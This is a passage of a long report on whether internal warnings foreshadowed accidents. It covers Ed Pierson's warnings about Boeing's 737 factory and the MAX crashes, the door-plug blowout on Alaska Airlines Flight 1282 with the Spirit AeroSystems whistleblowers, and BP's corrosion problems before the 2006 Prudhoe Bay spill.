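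Pierson's letter to Muilenburg led to calls in January 2019 with Michael Luttig, Boeing's general counsel and a former federal judge. Luttig told him that every 737 in service had passed thorough inspections after manufacture, and that Boeing had seen no problems in the rest of the fleet. Pierson proposed that an independent team analyse the quality data and interview mechanics, union leaders and junior managers. On 7 February he followed up with a long email containing, by his own count, about 35 claims about the factory.

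Padraic Fennelly, another Boeing lawyer, answered a week later. According to the exhibits in the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, Fennelly wrote that the company had gone through the concerns in detail with the leaders responsible for 737 production and quality, and that nothing in the production data, the inspections or the fleet's performance suggested hidden defects. Pierson replied that this was not enough. He later told the board that the leaders the lawyers consulted had been in charge while the factory got worse, and he asked whether anyone had talked to the people who built the planes.

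Pierson was right that checking fleet data was a weak test. A defect shows up in that data only after it has caused trouble, and a damaged wire may work for months before it fails. But Boeing's engineers had no obvious place to start looking, because Pierson had not identified a faulty part on a particular plane. The independent review he wanted might have found one.

On 19 February he wrote to all 12 directors. He asked them to order an independent assessment, share the results with the American and Indonesian authorities, and confirm by 15 April that they had done so. Otherwise, he wrote, he would have to "pursue another course of action". The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed 19 days later, before he had received any reply. He says none of the directors ever answered, including David Calhoun, who became chief executive in January 2020.

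Pierson had warned nobody outside Boeing before either crash. He explained in the February letter that he was giving the company every opportunity to act because only Boeing could fix its internal problems. On 12 March, two days after the second crash, he told the directors that he would contact federal regulators because he thought that would be faster.

### The NTSB and the FAA

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, first interviewed Pierson on 26 June 2019, more than three months after he began trying to reach it. The investigator was working only on the Ethiopian crash and had expected the call to take 15 minutes. Two days later, Pierson's lawyer asked the NTSB's chairman to pass the information to the investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia (Havian, 2019, *Whistleblower Information Regarding Boeing 737 Production Concerns and 737 MAX Crashes*).

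Sharon Bryson, the NTSB's managing director, replied on 6 August that Pierson's concerns fell "outside the scope of the NTSB's role" in the two investigations. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the NTSB was only assisting Indonesia and Ethiopia. Pierson told Congress that he was stunned, because accident investigators routinely review years of maintenance and training records. His objection is reasonable, since both planes were only months old when they crashed and their time in the factory made up a large part of their history.

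Pierson's statement to Congress leaves out another part of Bryson's letter. Bryson wrote that the NTSB representative who had spoken to Pierson had reviewed his information in the context of the investigations and would contact him with any questions. But she did not confirm that anyone had given his information to the Indonesian or Ethiopian investigators, which was what Havian had asked for. She suggested trying the Department of Transportation's inspector general. That office and the Justice Department both interviewed Pierson.

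The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), unlike the NTSB, has authority over aircraft factories. Havian wrote to its administrator, Stephen Dickson, on 17 September 2019. The agency logged the letter as a report to its safety hotline and sent an automated acknowledgement. A week later, an employee emailed some questions. Havian protested that Pierson was describing a pattern across the factory, not a few isolated mistakes. The FAA got in touch in late October to arrange a conversation, but it still had not interviewed Pierson by the hearing on 11 December.

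At the hearing, members of both parties asked Dickson why the FAA had done so little. He answered that it was looking into conditions at Renton, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Testifies on Unsafe Conditions at Boeing 737 Factory*. By March 2020 the FAA had questioned Pierson in person for three hours and interviewed more than a dozen Boeing employees. Pierson was impressed by the officials he met but called the agency's response "dangerously slow". He had given the FAA a list of people to contact, and in August 2020 the first person on it told him the agency had still not called.

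### Boeing's reply

In a written response to the testimony, Boeing praised Pierson for raising his concerns and pointed out that he had been able to brief both the head of the 737 programme and the general counsel in person. The company said he had given no specific information about any defect. It called his suggestion of a link to the crashes "completely unfounded", because no investigating authority had found that conditions in the factory contributed to them.

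Muilenburg had already told Congress in October 2019 that Boeing looked at each work location in the factory, added some quality checks and reported back to Pierson. Pierson says nobody reported back to him. When the committee's chairman asked whether Boeing had slowed production after the warnings of mid-2018, Muilenburg said it had not. The company cut output from 52 planes a month to 42 only in April 2019, after the second crash. It stopped the line in January 2020, with about 400 undelivered planes in storage because regulators had grounded the MAX.

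### The two sensors on the Lion Air plane

Pierson's case for a link between the factory and the crashes begins with the angle-of-attack sensors. Each sensor has a small vane on the side of the plane's nose that turns with the airflow, which the plane uses to calculate the angle at which its wings meet the air. MCAS pushed the nose down because a sensor gave it false readings. Pierson argued that investigators who looked only at MCAS were missing the first failure, that of the sensor. He said these sensors had a long record of reliability, yet two had failed on nearly new planes from a factory that was having trouble with wiring and tests. He told the committee that both sensors were brand new, that Boeing had installed and tested them at Renton, and that nobody had asked why they failed.

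This argument leaves out that the Lion Air plane crashed with a replacement sensor, not the one Boeing had fitted. The crew of a flight from Tianjin to Manado on 26 October 2018 saw warning flags for speed and altitude, according to Medcom.id. The problem kept returning, and on 28 October mechanics in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left sensor. The plane crashed the next day.

The replacement was second-hand. Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Miramar, Florida, had received it for maintenance in 2017, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). Indonesian investigators found that the company had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day the investigators published their final report.

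The sensor overstated the angle at which the wings met the air by 21 degrees. The mechanics in Denpasar did not notice, and FlightGlobal reported that investigators could not establish whether anyone had tested the sensor properly after fitting it. The false readings triggered MCAS more than 20 times on the final flight. The crews at Renton had nothing to do with the sensor or the calibration mistake.

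The sensor that the mechanics removed had come from the factory, and it was defective. Havian quoted the Indonesian findings on the defect in a letter to the FAA in November 2019. One of the sensor's two resolvers, which turn the vane's position into an electrical signal, worked only above about 60°C. Glue held a fine wire inside that resolver to two parts that expand by very different amounts when they warm up. As the sensor repeatedly heated and cooled, the parts pulled on the wire until it broke.

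The mechanics fitted the bad sensor only because the first one had failed, so this defect did play a part in the crash. But the glue was inside a sealed component from a supplier, Rosemount Aerospace (now part of Collins Aerospace). The wire broke from fatigue in ordinary use, so the sensor would probably have passed any test at Renton. Pierson's request that the FAA order airlines to check similar sensors made sense, because other planes could have had the same glue problem. But the defect doesn't support his theory that tired workers in the factory helped cause the crash.

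Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of factors. AVweb's *Lion Air* lists MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, the lack of documentation for pilots, crew mistakes, and poor maintenance, but not factory conditions.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian sensor

Pierson's case is stronger for the second crash. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report in December 2022. According to AIN (2023), it concluded that electrical faults present since the plane's production had made the heater of the left angle-of-attack sensor fail, which caused the false readings. In February 2019, before this plane crashed, Pierson had warned Boeing about electrical faults dating from production.

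The NTSB disagreed, saying in comments published in January 2023 that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor and broken off its vane. The board had already published its earlier comments on the draft report, an unusual step, because the Ethiopians had left them out of the final version (NTSB 2022). It also complained that the Ethiopians had given no details to support an electrical fault. The board's own conclusion relied partly on a fault analysis by Collins Aerospace, according to Claims Journal (2023).

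Neither side had the sensor. The Ethiopians argued that they had found no trace of a bird strike, such as a dead bird near the flight path. The NTSB answered that a partial search a week after the crash had not recovered the sensor either, according to *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings*. The failure to find a bird therefore proves little. Collins, which makes the sensor, had an interest in blaming a bird, and Ethiopia's government, which owns the airline, had an interest in blaming the manufacturer. The NTSB's explanation of a bird strike still seems more likely, since it at least rests on an analysis of how the sensor failed.

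Even if the Ethiopian investigators were right, their finding would only partly match Pierson's warning. The defect was the kind he had warned about and came from the same factory, but they did not trace it to overtime, out-of-sequence work or a missed inspection. Their finding does make Boeing's phrase "completely unfounded" look too strong today. No authority had blamed anything that happened during production when the company used the phrase in December 2019, but one had three years later.

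Pierson also collected 13 other incidents in which a MAX had a safety problem within weeks or months of entering service. Counting these and the crashes, he calculated that 4% of the MAX planes delivered had been in a safety incident. He acknowledged that he could not compare the figure with other aircraft, which makes it hard to interpret, because new planes of any type have faults. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as an incident.

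The House committee's Democratic staff were sympathetic to Pierson and devoted a large part of a chapter of their report to his warnings, but they wrote that there was "no evidence" that the production issues he identified had contributed to either crash. Republicans on the committee dismissed the report as "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but this finding weakened the Democratic staff's own case against Boeing. Pierson (2024) maintained at a Senate hearing that dangerous manufacturing conditions had led to both disasters.

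If Campbell had agreed in June 2018 to stop the line for a month, Boeing would have finished the Lion Air plane later, perhaps with fewer defects, but with the same MCAS software. The miscalibrated sensor would still have been in a spare-parts store. Pierson had good reasons to ask for the pause, and it would probably have made some 737s safer. But it would probably not have prevented either crash, unless the Ethiopian investigators were right about the cause of the second.

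### The employees who asked about MCAS

Several Boeing employees had asked about the fault that investigators did blame, years before Pierson wrote to Campbell. The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time, so one false reading was enough to set it off. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, and its staff found these exchanges among them:

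| Date | What the employee found or asked | What happened | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing repeated the result in internal documents | Never to the FAA or airline pilots |
| December 2015 | Was MCAS vulnerable if a single sensor failed? | Boeing kept the single sensor | An internal email |
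| 15 June 2016 | What would happen if the sensor's data were faulty? | A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down at once | A colleague |
| 16 June 2016 | Were repeated MCAS activations in a test a safety issue or a certification issue? | A colleague replied that he did not think it was a safety issue | A colleague |

The answer of 15 June 2016 was wrong, because MCAS did not shut down in either crash. The colleague who answered the other question that month was nearly right. He added that a pilot could fight MCAS and, over time, end up with the plane badly out of trim, so that the tail forced the nose down. The committee's staff noted that this happened on both flights.

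The December 2015 question came from an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf. So someone whose job was to protect the regulator's interests had noticed the weak point more than a year before the FAA certified the plane. But there is little sign that these employees saw their questions as warnings, and an engineer who gets a reassuring answer from a colleague has no particular reason to write to the chief executive.

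Boeing also had commercial reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and new systems could put that at risk. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan. Boeing later told the committee that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, but the committee replied that the name was only for use inside the company.

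On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did. The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. Before then, most FAA staff would have struggled to answer the questions Boeing's engineers were asking each other about the system.

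One design concern did reach senior managers. Some engineers wanted to give the MAX synthetic airspeed, a system that the Boeing 787 already had. It estimates the plane's speed from other data, including the angle of attack, so it can help reveal a faulty sensor. An internal Boeing document from March 2014 recommended it as one of eight changes to prevent pilots from losing control. An engineer later complained internally that managers had rejected the idea three times because of its cost and the risk of extra pilot training. According to the *Seattle Times*, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, made the final decision.

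The same engineer wrote to a Senate committee in June 2020 that his manager had told him in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The quotation is one person's memory of a conversation five years earlier. Synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed, but it would not have changed MCAS.

The best-known messages from Boeing employees had less to do with the crashes. In January 2020 the company released more than 100 pages of internal messages, including one from 2016 in which a pilot wrote that "clowns" had designed the plane. *'Designed by clowns…supervised by monkeys'* (Johnsson and Beene, 2020) reported that the writers were mostly technical pilots and staff who worked on the MAX flight simulators. Many of the messages complain about the simulators and their supplier. The FAA said it found no safety risk in the messages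 that it had not already identified. In a more relevant exchange, released earlier, Forkner told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. Boeing gave that exchange to federal investigators early in 2019, but not to the FAA.

Some employees may have kept quiet because they were afraid. The engineer who complained about synthetic airspeed wrote that "the fear of retaliation is high", despite the company's assurances. In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who did certification work for the FAA, and 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. When Congress asked Muilenburg about this, he pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report such pressure. That doesn't show how many were willing to report it, and the figures suggest that the people best placed to question MCAS felt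 discouraged from speaking up.

An engineer who wanted to take the matter to the FAA in 2016 would also have struggled to identify a rule that Boeing was breaking. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how Boeing had developed MCAS and what it had told the agency, and concluded in a draft report that the company had complied with the regulations. Without a suspected violation to report, the engineer could not have relied on AIR21 for protection.

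## Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems: production warnings before the 2024 door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. The rush of air pulled the shirt off a teenager in the row ahead, but all 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries. Boeing had built the plane at Renton, where Pierson had asked managers to stop the production line in 2018, and delivered it about three months before the accident.

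This time investigators did blame the factory. The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), traced the accident to a few days' work at Boeing's Renton plant in September 2023.

### How the panel came off

The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where the plane could have an extra exit. It is about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Twelve fittings along its edges sit just inside matching pads on the frame, so the plug can't move outwards unless it first slides up far enough to clear them. Four bolts stop it from sliding up. Boeing's engineers calculated that either of the two lower bolts alone would have kept it in place.

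All four bolts were missing. The bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore away. Lines of dirt near the seal showed that the plug had moved upward gradually on earlier flights. Even with the plug at its highest, the outside gap would have been only about half an inch wider than normal, too little for a pilot to notice on a routine walk around the plane.

Spirit AeroSystems of Wichita, Kansas, which builds most of the 737's fuselage, had delivered this fuselage with the plug's bolts in place. At Renton, Boeing found five bad rivets in the frame beside the plug. Spirit was responsible for replacing them, but Boeing first had to open the plug, which meant removing the bolts.

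| Date in 2023 | What happened at Renton |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Boeing asks Spirit's staff at the factory to deal with the rivets |
| 6 September | A Spirit contractor records them as replaced; Boeing finds them "just painted over" |
| 8–11 September | Spirit calls the damage acceptable and Boeing rejects this |
| 17 September | A supervisor finds nobody available who can open the plug and leaves the job for the weekday crew. A log entry notes that any removal needs a record first |
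| 18 September | Someone opens the plug by mid-morning. The door team's one expert on plugs is on leave |
| 19 September | Someone closes the plug in the evening, when none of the door team is at work. A photograph shows no bolts in the three visible positions |
| 20 September | An inspector signs off the area from the paperwork, without looking at the plane. Wall panels already cover the plug |

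No one created a removal record for the door plug. Boeing's rules require one from anyone who takes apart something that inspectors have already approved. The record cancels the earlier approval, lists what workers have to put back, and requires an inspector to sign for the result. Without it, the inspector on 20 September had no reason to think anyone had touched the plug.

Nobody who gave a statement to the NTSB said they knew who had opened or closed the door plug. A Boeing executive told reporters in June 2024 that the crew who move planes had closed it, but agreed at a hearing that August that the interviews did not show this.

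The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases where it applied. Four of the five door-team members the NTSB interviewed had worked on 737 doors for less than two years, and none of the four had ever opened a plug. They had learned on the job, mostly by doing routine tasks, and Boeing kept no record of what each had practised.

Boeing's files showed that workers had opened or removed a door plug 62 times before, on 28 planes, and every instance had a removal record. A search of the files can't find openings that nobody recorded, so the inspections after the accident are better evidence of how often workers left out the bolts. The FAA ordered checks on all 171 planes of this model, and the bolts were in place on every plane that airlines inspected. Boeing's workers often broke the rules on removals, but they had apparently left out a plug's bolts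 only once.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal process. It also blamed the FAA. In the year to September 2023, the agency's inspectors recorded 68 suspected breaches at Renton, none of which mentioned the removal instruction. But the FAA had dealt with 16 compliance problems involving that instruction since 2018, and Boeing had reported nine of them itself. The agency usually destroyed such records five years after closing a case, which made it harder for inspectors to see how long the problems had lasted. CBS News reported that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the failings should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA.

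### The employees who complained about removals

Between January 2019 and April 2024, Boeing employees whose names are not public filed 35 reports about the removal instruction through Speak Up, the company's internal reporting system. These reports concerned the procedure that failed in September 2023, so they were more closely related to the fault than any warning from a named whistleblower. The NTSB gives only the total, and some of the reports may have been minor or filed after the accident.

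Boeing tried to fix the problem, revising the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2020 it also sent staff 12 alerts about removals, one of them eight weeks before someone opened the plug, but an alert telling people to follow the instruction was little use to workers who couldn't tell whether it applied. In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment because the same mistakes kept recurring. Another assessment, on training, drew on Speak Up reports from experienced workers who said that new colleagues needed more training. Boeing had finished neither assessment when it built the Alaska plane. The revisions had probably made things worse, since a Boeing vice-president said that each attempt to clarify the instruction had made it more complex.

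The workers were right about training too. Boeing had lost many experienced people after the MAX grounding and during the pandemic, and from 2022 it hired quickly to raise production. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of its employees with more than ten years' experience was 25 or 30% after the accident, down from about 50% a decade earlier. Boeing never assessed how these changes might affect quality.

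### Joshua Dean and the inspectors at Spirit

Joshua Dean, a quality auditor at Spirit in Wichita, became the best-known of the people who had complained before the accident. In October 2022 he found that mechanics were drilling holes incorrectly in the aft pressure bulkhead, the dome at the back of the cabin that holds in cabin pressure. Dean said he told managers immediately, wrote up the fault in a formal audit, and raised it again around Christmas, calling it the worst he had found in the job. Gates and Rosenblatt report in *Whistleblower Josh Dean, of Boeing supplier Spirit AeroSystems, has died* that Dean said management did nothing.

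Spirit fired Dean in April 2023, after a separate fault was found in the fittings that hold the tail fin. Dean said he had missed this fault during the same audit because he was concentrating on the holes. He also said Spirit accused him of falsifying his audit paperwork, which he denied. In August, Spirit announced that it had found the misdrilled holes in planes built as early as 2019, confirming what Dean had said about the bulkhead ten months earlier.

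He then went outside the company for the first time, complaining to the FAA that Spirit had made him a scapegoat and had lied to the agency about the holes. In November 2023 the FAA replied that his allegations "were appropriately addressed under an FAA-approved safety program", and that it could not give details because of privacy rules. Gates and Rosenblatt thought the reply seemed to confirm that the complaint had substance, but Dean could not tell from it what had changed.

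The same month, he filed a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor. AIR21 sets a 90-day limit for complaints, and he had lost his job about seven months earlier, so Spirit could have argued that he filed too late. The case was still pending when he died of a sudden infection on 30 April 2024, aged 45.

Dean's account became public through a lawsuit about share prices. According to Law360's *Li et al v. Spirit AeroSystems Holdings, Inc. et al*, investors sued Spirit in May 2023, alleging that the company had concealed its quality problems. On 19 December they filed a longer complaint that included statements from Dean and other former employees.

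One was a former leader of the team that inspected finished fuselages before Spirit shipped them. He said that in February 2022 managers told his team to stop recording the exact number of defects. He replied by email that this would falsify the records, and lost his position as team leader the same day. He filed an ethics complaint, heard nothing for three weeks, and then wrote to Spirit's chief executive, Tom Gentile. About a month later Spirit upheld the complaint and gave him back his position, with back pay. He left that summer. Former colleagues told him that Spirit then moved the rest of the team because the inspectors found too many defects.

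The lawsuit could win money for shareholders, but it wasn't meant to get planes repaired. It also came too late for the Alaska plane, which was already in service when the suit was filed in December and lost its panel 17 days later. OPB's *A recent lawsuit alleges ‘excessive’ defects at Boeing parts supplier* (2024) described the case a week after the accident. Spirit had replaced Gentile the previous autumn as concern about defects grew. In February 2024, another former Spirit employee came forward to support Dean's claims, The Columbian reported.

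Spirit asked the court to dismiss the case and later settled it for $29.2 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2026, the month after Boeing bought Spirit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spirit Aero Investors’ $29.2 Million Accord Gets Court Nod* (2026). Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the former employees' accounts were true.

Dean had warned about a different part of the fuselage, and the plug's bolts were in place when it left Wichita, so he had not predicted the blowout, though the timing made it look as if he had. However, Boeing opened the plug only to reach five bad rivets that a Spirit supplier had installed. If inspectors in Wichita had caught the rivets, nobody at Renton would have needed to remove the bolts. Dean also said that layoffs during the pandemic had left Spirit short of experienced mechanics and inspectors, much as the NTSB later found at Boeing.

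### John Barnett and the 787

John Barnett, the 787 quality manager who filed a retaliation complaint in 2017, had raised his concerns years earlier at Boeing's factory in South Carolina. Boeing told Snopes (2024) that it had reviewed and addressed the issues he raised before he retired in 2017, and that its engineers had found no effect on safety. This was Boeing's own assessment of the issues, and Barnett had been pursuing a claim against the company.

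In March 2024, seven years after he went to the Department of Labor, he was still giving depositions in the case. He died that month in Charleston of a gunshot wound that the coroner's office described as self-inflicted, before a judge had decided whether Boeing had retaliated against him.

Barnett's complaints are only loosely related to the door-plug accident. They concerned another model, built on the other side of the country, and he had left more than six years before anyone opened the plug. However, the removal instruction applied to all of Boeing's airliner factories, and company audits found unauthorised removals on other production lines. Boeing's record-keeping problems therefore extended well beyond Renton, but this doesn't mean Barnett foresaw what would happen there.

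### Pierson's 2024 testimony and the later whistleblowers

On 17 April 2024 Pierson told a Senate subcommittee that the factory conditions he blamed for the two MAX crashes had also led to the Alaska Airlines accident. He said that nothing had changed at Boeing since the crashes and that, if anything, the conditions had got worse.

His case is much stronger for the Alaska plane than for the other two. In September 2023, the plane kept moving down the production line while its rivets still needed repair, and someone opened the door plug without making the required record. This happened in the same factory and was the kind of mistake he had feared in 2018.

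Pierson's warnings about exhaustion and haste fit the accident less well. By 2023 Renton was building only about 30 to 38 planes a month, far fewer than when he wrote. The supervisor on 17 September also left the plug for the weekday crew, although the repair had been pending for more than two weeks. Most of the production workers the NTSB interviewed did not consider the pressure on them undue, but they were a small group. The NTSB had planned to survey Boeing's staff more widely. It postponed the survey when Boeing's machinists went on strike in September 2024, then cancelled it because the answers would no longer describe the factory of 2023. It concluded that it could not judge whether there had been harmful pressure on the line. Pierson may be right that conditions had worsened, and the loss of experienced staff supports him, but the evidence is inconclusive.

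Homendy told Congress that, according to Boeing, no records documented the removal. The following week, Pierson called this "a criminal cover-up" and said he had given the FBI records of the hectic work on the plane. The NTSB relied on records of the work around the plug, including log entries, text messages and the photograph, but concluded that whoever opened the plug never made a removal record, which would mean Boeing had no such record to hide.

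Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, testified before the Senate on the same day, according to Fortune (2024). Sam Mohawk, who also worked in quality at Boeing, came forward later that year, and Senate staff wrote a memorandum about his claims. Both men went public only after the accident. The FAA's administrator encouraged whistleblowers to come forward during this period. The NTSB reports that the FAA investigated every complaint, but does not say how many were justified.

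### Reporting and oversight since the accident

Boeing revised the removal instruction again in June 2024 and allowed only workers who had completed new training to create removal records. New members of the door team must now perform each task ten times under supervision. Boeing and Spirit also redesigned the plug so that loose bolts hang from it on cords and workers can't fit the wall panels until the plug is secure. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start installing the new design in 2026.

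Boeing also made Speak Up easier to use. More than 70,000 employees attended meetings where they could suggest improvements to safety and quality, and where managers learned more about the problems with training and removals.

Getting employees to trust the reporting system is harder. In February 2024 an expert panel set up by Congress reported that employees in Boeing's certification unit doubted whether it would protect them from retaliation. One of the door team's leads told the NTSB that he did not believe reports were anonymous, and that he had felt subject to reprisal while Boeing looked for whoever had opened the plug. The NTSB pointed out that anyone who knew more about the plug would not feel comfortable saying so in that environment. Fear of reprisal may be one reason investigators never found out who opened it.

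After the accident, the FAA stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production, sent more inspectors to Renton and Wichita, and began weekly meetings with the company's managers. Boeing must also have a full safety management system, including employee reporting, by 2027. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general found similar weaknesses in the FAA's own oversight, and the FAA set target dates as late as March 2028 for fixing them.

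By November 2026 Boeing was preparing to build more 737s. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the FAA had added the model to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, north of Renton. The agency still had to complete an audit before Boeing could deliver planes from the new Everett line and speed up production.

Don Ruhmann, Boeing's chief safety officer, spoke about the increase at a conference in Montreal that month. He said that managers who relied on dashboards and reports risked losing touch, because difficult information usually emerges first on the factory floor. He added that employees would keep raising concerns only if they felt heard, respected and above all protected, according to airliners.de's *Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen* (2026). Such protection might persuade someone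 to admit opening a plug without recording it. But employees had been reporting problems with the removal instruction for years, and Boeing still hadn't fixed it when the Alaska plane was built.

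## BP Alaska: corrosion workers' warnings before the 2006 Prudhoe Bay spill

Early on 2 March 2006, a worker driving through the Prudhoe Bay oilfield, on Alaska's North Slope, smelled oil and stopped. He had found the largest spill in the region's history, according to *BP North Slope Spill Reveals A History of Substandard Environmental Performance* (Fineberg, 2006). More than 200,000 gallons had leaked through a corroded hole in a pipeline that BP operated. In August, BP found a second pipeline leaking and began to shut down the field, which produced about 8% of the oil produced in the United States.

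BP's workers had complained about its corrosion programme for years, and lawyers hired by the company had confirmed some of their complaints. But most of the complaints were about staffing, intimidation or other equipment. The most direct written comments about the two pipelines that leaked were in routine emails about budgets and meters, and few of the senders seem to have thought they were giving a warning.

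### How a slow pipeline corrodes from inside

Oil comes out of the ground at Prudhoe Bay mixed with water, gas and sand. Processing plants remove most of these, and two transit lines then carry the oil to the start of the trans-Alaska pipeline. BP had operated the western line since 1977 and took over the eastern line in 2000 after merging with the oil company ARCO.

Processed oil may still contain up to 0.35% water and sediment, or 700 barrels a day on a line that carries 200,000. Fast-moving oil carries the water along as droplets, but when the oil moves slowly, water and sand settle on the bottom of the pipe, especially in dips, and the steel corrodes where the water touches it. Sediment makes this worse by trapping water against the steel, sheltering bacteria that speed up corrosion, and blocking the chemical inhibitor that BP adds to protect the pipe.

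Engineers had sized both lines for much more oil than the roughly 200,000 barrels a day that each carried by 2006. Steve Marshall, the president of BP's Alaskan subsidiary, estimated at a September 2006 hearing that each had carried at least 500,000 barrels a day at the field's peak (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *BP's Pipeline Spills at Prudhoe Bay*, 2006). The pipes stayed full, so the oil was moving at no more than 40% of its speed at the peak.

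The oil in the western line was also changing, because Gathering Center 2, one of the plants that fed it, was handling a growing amount of viscous oil, a thick kind that brings up extra sand. BP's investigators wrote that the plant's output of viscous oil rose from about 1,500 barrels a day in January 2000 to a peak of about 16,000, though Marshall thought the increase had started only in 2004. The plant also once accidentally released nearly 10,000 barrels of water into the line, and BP did not clean the line afterwards.

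### What pigs and coupons reveal

A pig is a device that travels through a pipeline, usually pushed by the oil. BP had four main ways to find out what was happening inside the transit lines.

| Tool | What it reveals | What it can miss | Use on the transit lines before the spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning pig, which scrapes the pipe | How much sediment, wax and scale comes out | How thin the wall is | Western line in 1990 and 1998; eastern line in 1990 |
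| Smart pig, which measures corrosion and wall thickness | Pits along the whole line, including buried sections | Damage that develops after the run | Western line last in 1998; eastern line last in 1992 |
| Coupon, a piece of metal that workers leave in the pipe and later analyse | The corrosion rate near that point | Corrosion elsewhere, including in dips | Four times a year |
| Ultrasonic gauge, which an inspector holds against the outside | Wall thickness over about a foot of pipe | Pipe inside a buried casing | Spot checks |

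The western line leaked at a caribou crossing, where it ran through a buried casing. The 1998 smart pig inspection had found six pits there, including one at the spot that later leaked, where corrosion had removed 9% of the wall's thickness. The line was then 21 years old, and at that rate the steel would have lasted another two centuries. Instead, the remaining 91% corroded away in about eight years, more than 25 times as fast. Smart pigs measure pits only approximately, but the two rates would differ greatly even if the measurement was far off.

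Marshall told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the 1998 run had shown the line to be in good condition. That was fair for this pit, but elsewhere the pig had found many pits 30 to 50% of the way through the wall. Operators repeat the measurement because corrosion speeds up when the oil or the flow changes. Alyeska, which runs the trans-Alaska pipeline, sends a cleaning pig through it at least every two weeks and a smart pig every three years.

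BP knew even less about the eastern line. When ARCO cleaned it in the early 1990s, the pigs dislodged so much scale that it clogged the strainers at the first pump station. Marshall said he understood that ARCO's smart pig had not produced good data either. If so, the line had gone without a reliable internal inspection for longer than the 14 years its inspection record suggests.

BP ran about 370 cleaning pigs a year elsewhere on the North Slope. It concentrated on pipes carrying unprocessed oil, gas and water, where Marshall said unchecked corrosion could remove a quarter of an inch of steel a year. It also inspected places prone to corrosion as often as every three to six months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP describes Prudhoe Bay pipeline anticorrosion work*. Giving priority to those pipes made sense, but it doesn't explain why the company went so long without pigging the transit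 lines.

### Richard Woollam and the $20 million of meters

Richard Woollam managed BP's Corrosion, Inspection and Chemicals group in Alaska. On 7 January 2001 he emailed Kip Sprague, an inspection specialist, to ask whether they could smart-pig both transit lines. Alaska's environmental regulator wanted BP to be able to detect a leak of 1% of the flow, and the necessary meters would cost $20 million. Woollam suggested offering to run a smart pig through each line every three years instead, at about $50,000 a run, or about $100,000 for both lines.

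The $50,000 did not cover all the work. Sprague replied the next day that the pigs were too long for the launchers, that the oil was moving more slowly than the pigs' makers recommended, and that BP would have to rearrange pipes on the eastern line. He said the western line had "quite a bit" of internal damage, mostly small networks of pits along the bottom, which he thought were growing very slowly. He had "nothing to offer" on the eastern line because there had been little or no inspection of it. Woollam forwarded the reply to another colleague and asked for the inspection data on both lines.

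Five years before the spill, BP's corrosion manager knew that the western line had pits along its bottom and that the company knew almost nothing about the eastern one. He had also proposed the remedy that experts later said BP should have used, but he proposed it as a cheap way to satisfy a regulator.

The meters might not have caught the 2006 leak. Oil escaped for about five days before anyone noticed, at an average of about 1,000 barrels a day. The leaking section carried Gathering Center 2's output of roughly 100,000 barrels a day, so the loss was close to the 1% that the meters had to detect. A smart pig would probably have had a better chance of preventing the spill, because it could have found the pit before any oil escaped.

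In May 2001 Woollam learned that managers had put smart pigging on hold to save money, although it is unclear whether this affected the transit lines. He wrote that this seemed "a poor choice", and one of his team leaders arranged to argue for the programme. That October, with his group over budget, Woollam stopped adding inhibitor to pipes that carried waste water and proposed cutting inspection crews by about a third for the rest of the year. After a more senior manager objected, he agreed to resume adding the inhibitor and to drop the proposed cut to the crews. He also planned to reverse some other increases in inhibitor, adding, "do this quietly".

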